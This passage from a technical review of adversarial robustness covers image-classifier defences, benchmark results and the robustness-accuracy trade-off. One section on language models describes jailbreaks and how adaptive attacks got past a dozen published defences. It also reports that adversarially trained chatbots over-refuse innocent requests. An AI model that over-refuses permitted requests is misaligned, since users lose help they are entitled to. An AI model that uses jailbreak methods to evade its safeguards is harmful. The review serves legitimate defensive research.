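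Several papers in both reviews combined a new defence with adversarial training and reported better results than adversarial training alone. These combinations are probably the most informative cases. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

| Component added to adversarial training | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under a better attack | Adversarial training without it |
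|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes the network's output change abruptly as the image changes. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Mixup inference blends the image with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. The first three additions left the network less robust than adversarial training alone, and the fourth made almost no difference.

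Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the examples that its own attack finds. If an added component hides the worst examples from that attack, the network trains on weak ones and has no protection once an attacker gets round the component. The same thing can happen to a variant of adversarial training. One of the thirteen defences adversarially trained a separate detector for each class, and an attack with a better-designed loss function reduced its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD training.

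The tallies of seven out of nine and thirteen out of thirteen show that a new defence's published robustness deserves little trust until outsiders have attacked it. They are weaker evidence about whether randomness can work as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each idea, not a representative sample, and said the underlying techniques might still have some merit. Several of the 22 defences randomised the input, but only two put randomness inside the network: stochastic activation pruning, which fell to 0% in the 2018 review, and a classifier that draws random internal codes for each image. Neither review tested the simplest design, a standard classifier with random noise added to its activations.

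### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has also earned its reputation through steady, measurable progress. The figures below, from RobustBench, are for selected adversarially trained networks at 8/255. A WideResNet is a common type of image classifier, and the two numbers after its name describe its depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
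|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
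| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for much of the early rise, including the nine points between the first two rows, where the network is the same size. After that, data seems to have mattered most. The two rows for 2020 come from the same paper and use the same architecture, and extra images added almost nine points. By 2023, the same architecture had gained about five more points with images from a better generator. The quality of the images evidently matters as well as the quantity, since 50 million of these improved robustness more than 100 million older ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) similarly links the records on CIFAR-10 to 50 million additional images, and strong results on ImageNet to larger models.

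The last row is the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network still headed the ranking in April 2026. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, an enormous amount for a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. They chose the network and dataset sizes with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs that predicts the loss of larger ones. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one version of the law is

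$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the team fitted to its results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. In this law, imperfect images raise both $E$ and the term for dataset size.

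According to the fitted law, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate. If the computation quadruples, for instance, the network should have about twice as many weights and train on about twice as many images. By this standard, the record holder of 2023 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, about a point higher. They also trained a network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7%, so real CIFAR-10 photographs are not essential at this scale.

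The law predicts, however, that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the team's estimate for people. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. The team estimates that this would take 25,000 high-end GPUs 3,000 years.

These predictions are somewhat uncertain because the team fitted the law to WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights, then extrapolated it over many orders of magnitude. The law also assumes the current training method, and a more efficient one would change the curve. Still, the approach behind the gains since 2020, using more computation and more synthetic images, seems to be reaching its limit, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress now depends on better algorithms and architectures.

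### When a record is an artefact of the test

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them, which is not always the AutoAttack figure. The two figures differ for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation to remove small variations of the internal features around their average. The idea is that these variations do little for ordinary accuracy but help the attacker. With MeanSparse added, the record network from Bartoldson's group scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a new record, but gradient attacks that used BPDA to get past the added operation reduced this to 73.10%.

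The adapted figure is slightly below the original network's 73.71%. The designers also added MeanSparse to another leading CIFAR-10 network, and its figure fell from 72.08% to 68.94% under the adapted attack, below the 71.07% of the network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just under the original network's figure. In all three cases, the apparent gain came from MeanSparse's effect on the attack, and the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

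Another entry, a network with a component based on differential equations, dropped even more, from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% against adversarial examples transferred from a related network. AutoAttack alone therefore isn't enough to evaluate an unusual defence, even a deterministic one. Tramèr and colleagues made the same point in 2020, when AutoAttack only partially defeated two defences that they had broken completely with hand-designed attacks.

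On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leader in April 2026 was a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, trained with 50 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 75.22% and its robust accuracy 42.66%, so even the best network misclassified more than half of the images under attack. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the best network on the ranking in mid-2024 had a robust accuracy of 59.56%. MeanSparse's designers reported raising this to 59.64%, but adapted attacks erased far larger gains on the CIFAR datasets. The leading ImageNet networks have been transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, whereas WideResNets dominate the smaller datasets.

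### What the ranking leaves out

Croce and colleagues accept a defence on RobustBench only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, its forward pass is deterministic, and it does not run an optimisation loop. They argue that defences that break these rules, apart from those with a proof of robustness, often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

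The reviews of 2018 and 2020 give good reason to suspect randomised defences. But because RobustBench excludes them, its ranking can't support the claim that adversarial training beats noisy activations. The ranking compares only deterministic networks, and among those the adversarially trained ones are clearly the most robust.

The main ranking also covers only one kind of change to the image. Adversarially trained networks are often weaker against attacks that they did not train on, and some ordinary disturbances also reduce their accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, since Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps on average across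 the full set of simulated corruptions.

Evidence from outside the standard benchmarks is also mixed. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors of faked faces on a mixture of ordinary images and 20% adversarial ones, with a perturbation budget of 9/255. When the attack images came from the same dataset and the same type of detector, training on PGD examples reduced the attacks' success rate from 85.7% to 20.2%, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. The results were much worse on a second dataset that the detectors had not trained on, where training on FGSM examples raised the success rate from 53% to 66.1%.

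Even the favourable result probably overstates the benefit. The team made its attack images using the original detectors, not the retrained ones, so it did not test the retrained detectors against a white-box attacker. The study still suggests that robustness can fail to carry over when the images in use differ from those in training, as they normally do for a deployed detector.

### Language models

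Both kinds of defence also exist for language models, where the attacker typically wants a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. Adversarial training is difficult at this scale because it requires so much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether making such large models robust is feasible at all, given how much computation even CIFAR-10 requires. Attacks are also harder to generate for text, because an attacker can't move a word by a small gradient step, and searching for the worst wording of every training prompt is slow.

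In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its text. They trained models to refuse harmful requests even under the worst perturbation they could find, which also made the models more robust to attacks on the text itself. Sheshadri and colleagues, also in 2024, instead searched for the most harmful changes to the activations of inner layers, where noisy-activation methods make random changes. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with an earlier method that searched over text, and training needed far less computation. The main risk to usefulness is excessive refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarially trained models could refuse innocent requests phrased like harmful ones, a fault that common benchmarks can miss.

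SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over whether the model's answers comply with the request. Prompts that attackers find by automatic optimisation often stop working after a few character changes, and in the original tests SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one such attack to below 1%. It also made ordinary answers slightly worse, and it needs several runs of the model for each prompt. It is probably less effective against jailbreaks written in plain, persuasive language, because their meaning survives a few typing errors.

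Independent attacks have since been as effective against defences for language models as they were against those for image classifiers. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences, including some that retrain the model to resist attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adversarial training gained its reputation in image classification because it withstood this kind of test, but it has no comparable record yet in language models.

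## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost, and is the loss unavoidable?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on most image datasets. On CIFAR-10, networks adversarially trained at a perturbation budget of 8/255 are about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same design. The loss is smaller at lower budgets and larger on CIFAR-100. Most of this loss is probably not inherent to the images, but no method has yet removed it.

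### 186 robust networks against undefended ones

A paper on a new defence usually reports the defended network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same network would have without the defence. A reported clean accuracy of 84% could therefore reflect a loss of two points or ten. Niklas Bunzel compiled *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, to supply the missing comparison. It covers 186 robust networks from the four tracks of RobustBench: 98 for CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, 20 for CIFAR-10 in L2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

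For each network, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of several undefended reference models from the network's own. Some references came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Others were networks with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
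|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or similar architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| Exactly the same architecture | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |
| Median published model | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Best published model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Ten most robust networks against the best published model | −5.85 | −5.70 | −21.21 | −13.06 |

The right baseline for measuring the loss of clean accuracy depends on the decision. The same-architecture figures suit someone who has settled on an architecture and is deciding whether to train it adversarially, while someone choosing between a robust network and the most accurate model available needs the comparison with the best model. On ImageNet, using the best model as the baseline raises the apparent loss from 8.5 points to 17.9, because that model, CoCa, also had a more modern design and was trained on huge numbers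 of captioned images from outside ImageNet. The median is harder to interpret because it depends on which results people happened to submit. The ImageNet results range from 38.1%, for models given only one or a few examples of each class, to 91.0%.

*VanillaBench* also offers "no extra data" references, which are supposed to leave out models trained on outside images. On all four tracks, the best of these has the same accuracy as the best model overall. On ImageNet that is CoCa's 91.0%, so the filter evidently let through a model trained on outside images. Bunzel filtered the models using a label in Papers with Code and warns that the label may be unreliable. We therefore can't use these references to judge how well an undefended model does when trained only on the standard images.

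The same-architecture figures also have problems. For 94 networks, Bunzel found no published result for the exact architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100 this seems to have caused an error. The most robust network there, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the figure listed for this architecture on CIFAR-10. The gap would be 5.6 points against an undefended WideResNet-28-10, which scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. The figure of 14.0 points for exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from only ten networks.

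Other choices make the loss of clean accuracy look too small. The ImageNet references use the original training recipes, and newer recipes give the same architectures higher accuracy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data, while the undefended references from the original architecture papers generally did not.

The ten most robust networks on each track come closer to the best undefended model's clean accuracy than the average robust network does. On the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track, their clean accuracy averages 93.65% (a figure caption in *VanillaBench* puts the maximum at 64%, but the tables contradict it). Clean and robust accuracy rise together across the ranking because larger networks and more data improve both. The trade-off appears when only the training method changes.

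Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made that more controlled comparison in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. On each of four datasets, they trained the same network with and without PGD adversarial training and attacked it with ten steps of PGD. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

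| Dataset | Budget (L-infinity) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.51% | 99.48% | 86.01% | 98.03% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |

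The loss in clean accuracy ranges from almost nothing on MNIST to ten percentage points on CIFAR-10. Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the robust figures overstate robustness, but the clean figures don't depend on the attack used for testing.

### A dataset where the conflict is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some of the loss may be inevitable. They constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from.

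The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose $p = 0.9$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.02y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when the noise shifts it more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses this average is right 97.7% of the time.

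An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can move each weak feature against the label, which changes the mean of the average from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$ and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

A cleverer combination of the features doesn't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

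$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.9$ the bound is $9\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy.

The factor of nine comes from inputs whose strong feature indicates one class while their weak features have the distribution of the other. On clean data, 10% of inputs have this conflict, and their weak features indicate the correct class. An attacker can give every input the weak features of the wrong class. Then 90% of inputs have the conflict, but their strong feature indicates the correct class. The classifier can't distinguish these attacked inputs from the clean ones, so each clean error it avoids by relying on the weak features causes nine errors under attack.

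Results from real networks were at least compatible with this. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, presumably because the perturbed images acted as extra training examples. With more images, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy.

### Are real image classes too close together?

In the constructed problem the two classes overlap, so even a perfect classifier makes some mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked whether real image classes also overlap by measuring the L-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the closest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet also had gaps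 larger than twice their perturbation limits, once the team excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

If classes are at least $2r$ apart, there exists a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to a budget of $r$. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker alters a cat image by 0.031, the result is at most 0.031 from a real cat. If the classes really are 0.212 apart, it is also at least 0.181 from any real dog, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and colleagues also showed that the classifier's scores change only gradually as the image changes, and argued that neural networks could represent such a function.

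They concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to these image-classification tasks. In their view, the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the classes overlap and the perturbation budget is at least as large as the distance between the classes' average weak features, and neither condition holds for the benchmark images. This is a good reply to the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict on CIFAR-10, but it is less helpful for building a robust network, because constructing the ideal classifier requires every possible image of each class. A training set contains only a sample, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat image in it.

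Separation in pixel values also doesn't guarantee separation in meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, so a classifier that kept those labels would disagree with what people see. Training a network to keep them could plausibly make it less accurate on ordinary images, although the study did not test this.

Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They noted that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile patterns that robust training would stop them from using. This leaves open whether a network could learn better patterns from more data.

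### Too little data, or too small a network

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Yang and colleagues correctly classified 99.84% of its clean training images but only 83.51% of the clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the training images robustly, but it generalised less well to new ones. Some of this gap is due to robust overfitting, which early stopping reduces.

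Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such a gap. In their model, the points in each class are normally distributed around the class average. They chose the spread so that a single training example is enough to train an accurate classifier. A robust classifier needs many more, and the number grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present the same argument.

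To see why, suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with a class average of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights $w$. On a new input the margin averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. The noise in the weights does little harm because its effects mostly cancel when summed over the 10,000 values.

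An attacker with a budget of 0.5 subtracts $0.5\,\|w\|_1$ from the margin. The noise doesn't cancel in $\|w\|_1$, because it is a sum of absolute values. $\|w\|_1$ is about 40,700, so the attacker can subtract about 20,000 and make nearly every answer wrong. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and $\|w\|_1$ to about 11,700. The attacker can then subtract only about 5,800. This leaves a comfortable margin of about 4,200, so the classifier is both accurate and robust.

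This explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) addresses the lost clean accuracy by constructing a problem that has a perfectly accurate and robust solution. In that problem, robust training on a small sample still gave worse predictions on ordinary new points than standard training did, though the difference shrank as the sample grew.

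They suggested robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary classifier first labels many unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on both these and the original labelled images. The same group's follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), proved that for linear regression this gives the best possible robust error without raising the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every labelled dataset size they tried. The unlabelled images seem to matter a lot, since a version by Yang and colleagues that used only labelled data had a clean accuracy of about 84–85%, hardly better than plain adversarial training.

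Results on RobustBench also support the explanation based on data. Between 2020 and 2023, extra training images helped raise the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 85.29% to 93.25% while also making it more robust. An inherent conflict of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described would not go away with more data, so most of the ten-point loss on CIFAR-10 was probably not inherent, though the few remaining points could be. Undefended networks might also improve with the same extra images, so comparing 93.25% with the usual 95–96% for undefended WideResNets may understate the remaining loss.

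The evidence on network size is weaker. *Kernels, Data & Physics* describes theoretical results in which a function needs more parameters to fit the data while changing slowly with its input. Robust networks do change more slowly. Yang and colleagues searched near each CIFAR-10 image for the steepest change in the network's output. The average was 426 for the ordinary network, 26 for PGD adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with $\beta = 6$. But a network that already fits nearly all its attacked training images is unlikely to gain much from size alone.

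### Tuning β and adding dropout

The simplest way to recover clean accuracy is to accept less robustness, for instance by lowering $\beta$ in TRADES.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD of 84.96% and 43.66% at $\beta = 1$, 85.55% and 46.63% at $\beta = 3$, and 84.46% and 48.58% at $\beta = 6$. Tuning is worthwhile, since $\beta = 1$ was worse than $\beta = 3$ on both measures. But clean accuracy at every setting was more than eight points below the undefended network's 93.81%. On Restricted ImageNet, $\beta = 1$ gave 79.90% under PGD and 92.27% on clean images, only 1.2 points below the undefended network's clean accuracy.

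Dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero during training, helped more than changing $\beta$. With $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, it left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.69% and raised accuracy under PGD to 52.32%. On SVHN with $\beta = 3$, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. These results fit the view that poor generalisation causes much of the loss in accuracy. Adding dropout to PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also raised clean accuracy, by 1.7 points, but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

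### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Another approach is to keep two networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an adversarially trained classifier with a more accurate undefended one, without retraining either. The mixture's probability for each class $i$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{std}}_i(x) + \alpha\,p^{\text{rob}}_i(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is at least one half. This works because adversarially trained networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On a clean image that the robust network would get wrong, it is usually unsure, so the standard network can correct it.

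If $\alpha = 0.6$, the standard network can add at most 0.4 to any class. When the robust network's top class leads every other class by more than $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$, the standard network cannot change the answer, even if the attacker controls its output completely. If $\alpha$ were below one half, the standard network could always change the robust network's answer. MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's scores with a three-parameter formula that widens the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

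On CIFAR-100, the mixture had a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%. It was 7.86 points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust network at the time, and only 0.87 points less accurate under attack. Its clean and robust accuracies were 95.19% and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet.

Of the remedies here, this mixture recovers the most clean accuracy for the least loss of robustness. Bai and colleagues tested the whole mixture against AutoAttack and against attacks adapted to the mixture. The limit on the standard network's influence also gives good reason to believe the result, provided the robust network's confidence remains high under attack. However, each prediction requires running two networks, and some of the gain on ImageNet comes from training the standard network on a larger dataset. The mixture also depends on adversarial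 training for all its robustness, so it reduces the loss of clean accuracy without explaining why a single network suffers that loss.

### Smaller perturbations near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reduced the training perturbation for images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can get misclassified with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255). Reducing it to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly affected the final robustness, and using 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for all the other images seriously damaged robustness. Training on full-strength perturbations of images near the decision boundary therefore seems to lower clean accuracy without adding much robustness.

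Their method, RAAT, uses the smaller perturbation for these images. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. The network learns to make its prediction for the blend match a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This encourages its output to change smoothly between nearby versions of an image.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%, and RAAT, the method of Wang and colleagues, reached 83.69% and 47.94%. On a similar network, adding RAAT to ReBAT, a strong existing variant of adversarial training, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

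RAAT improves both numbers, and AutoAttack is a reasonable test because the trained model is an ordinary deterministic network. But an undefended ResNet-18 scores about 93% on CIFAR-10, so RAAT recovered less than one point of a ten-point loss. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy was 87.54%, against 87.49% for PGD adversarial training, which is well within the variation between runs.

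### Dummy classes and a trade-off that did not break

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, made the most ambitious claim, that it may be too strict to require a network to put a clean image and its attacked version in the same class. The evidence was that four kinds of adversarial training tend to fail on the same images. For over 80% of test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none, and up to 40% of the adversarial examples fooled all four. This overlap could equally mean that some images are hard to classify robustly with the available data, whatever the labels.

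DUCAT, a method from Wang and colleagues, gives the network a second, "dummy" output for each class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". In training, a clean image of a cat is labelled mostly "cat" and partly "dummy cat", while an attacked one is labelled mostly "dummy cat" and partly "cat". At prediction time, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". The network can therefore treat clean and attacked images differently and still give the right final answer. Wang and colleagues reported that DUCAT improved both accuracy and robustness, which usually trade off against each other.

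Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that standard attacks had been aiming at the wrong target. AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below the highest other score. The easiest way to do this is often to raise "dummy cat", which the system then converts back to "cat". For instance, if the scores change from 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog" to 2, 6 and 3, the attack has achieved its own goal but the final answer is still correct. A successful attack must make some other class beat both:

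$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for output $i$, $K$ is the number of real classes, and $y+K$ is the dummy output for the true class $y$. DAWA lowers both scores and puts more weight on whichever is higher. The next table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after up to 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues measured the figures without dummy classes for *Robust Alignment*, using the same type of network. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images, and consistency training teaches the network to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image.

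| Training method | Clean accuracy without dummy classes | Clean accuracy with them | AutoAttack without dummy classes | AutoAttack with them | DAWA with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

Dummy classes add six points of clean accuracy to PGD adversarial training, but they do so by giving up robustness, which falls by about 17 points under the DAWA attack. Under AutoAttack, robustness had appeared to rise by twelve points. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy of the PGD version is 25.20% under AutoAttack but 10.55% under DAWA.

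Tuning $\beta$ would probably have been a better way to make that exchange. At $\beta = 1$, the small TRADES network trained by Zhang and colleagues had 87.01% clean accuracy and still had 44.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD. That attack is weaker than a thorough adaptive one, and the networks differ, but this is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

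## What is stochastic relaxation, and how are noisy activations built?

Suppose part of a network computes $f(h)$ from the activations $h$. Stochastic relaxation replaces this with $f(h+\xi)$, where $\xi$ is random noise, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each run draws new noise, so the same image can produce different outputs. The designer can train and predict with single outputs or with the average over the noise.

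### Where the phrase comes from

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, used the term "stochastic relaxation" for an algorithm that restores blurred and noisy pictures. The algorithm visits the pixels in turn and picks a new value for each at random, with probabilities that depend on the neighbouring pixels. A method that accepts only improvements gets stuck once no single change helps. Stochastic relaxation can move on to a better picture because its random changes sometimes make the picture worse. A parameter called temperature, which the algorithm gradually lowers, controls how random the changes are.

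In later work on optimisation, stochastic relaxation usually means minimising an average of a function $f(x)$ instead of the function itself. The average is the expected value of $f(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from a probability distribution $P_\theta$, and it is minimised by adjusting $\theta$. Müller and Glasmachers (2020) give this definition in *Non-local Optimization*. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits this version to Geman and Geman too, although their algorithm drew samples and did not minimise an average. The average is useful because it can be smooth when $f$ is not. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for One-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2019) relies on this to choose a network's design. A choice between two designs has no gradient, but the expected loss changes smoothly with the probability of choosing each one.

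Müller and Glasmachers illustrate the smoothing with the Rastrigin function, a standard test for optimisers. In one dimension, a common form is $x^2 - 10\cos(2\pi x)$, a bowl covered in deep ripples. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

$$\theta^2 + \sigma^2 - 10\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi\theta).$$

At $\sigma = 0.52$, the factor in front of the cosine has shrunk from 10 to about 0.05, and the bowl has a single minimum. Müller and Glasmachers also show that, for noise of this kind and a differentiable $f$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. An attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of a noisy network by averaging its gradients over many runs, as EOT does.

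Papers on adversarial examples rarely use the term stochastic relaxation. They usually speak of stochastic or randomised defences, or of stochastic neural networks.

### What noise does to one unit

A ReLU unit, the most common kind in image classifiers, outputs its input $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$. With normal noise of standard deviation $s$ added to the input, the mean output is

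$$u\,\Phi(u/s) + s\,\phi(u/s),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The slope of this mean is $\Phi(u/s)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Input $u$ | Output without noise | Mean output at $s = 1$ | Slope without noise | Slope of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
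| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.84 |

Only the mean is smooth, because on any single run the unit still has a slope of either 0 or 1. At $u = -1$, it is active in about 16% of runs. The output also varies widely between runs. At $u = 0$, its standard deviation is 0.58, larger than its mean of 0.40. Averaging 50 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.08.

The average can also be calculated without sampling. In *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise*, Jin, Dundar and Culurciello (2015) treated each pixel as a normal variable and passed a mean and a variance through every layer, using the ReLU formula above. The result is approximate, because the output of a ReLU isn't normally distributed, but the finished network is deterministic. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 72.3% to 78.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.1% to 88.9%. The test was easy because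 the attack moved each colour value by only half a level, a sixteenth of the usual amount, and Jin and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each attack strength.

### Training under noise penalises curvature

If the noise is small and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h+\xi)\big] \approx L(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 L(h).$$

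The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to push an activation up as down. This leaves the trace, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each activation. Training with noise therefore favours weights that give the loss little curvature around the training examples.

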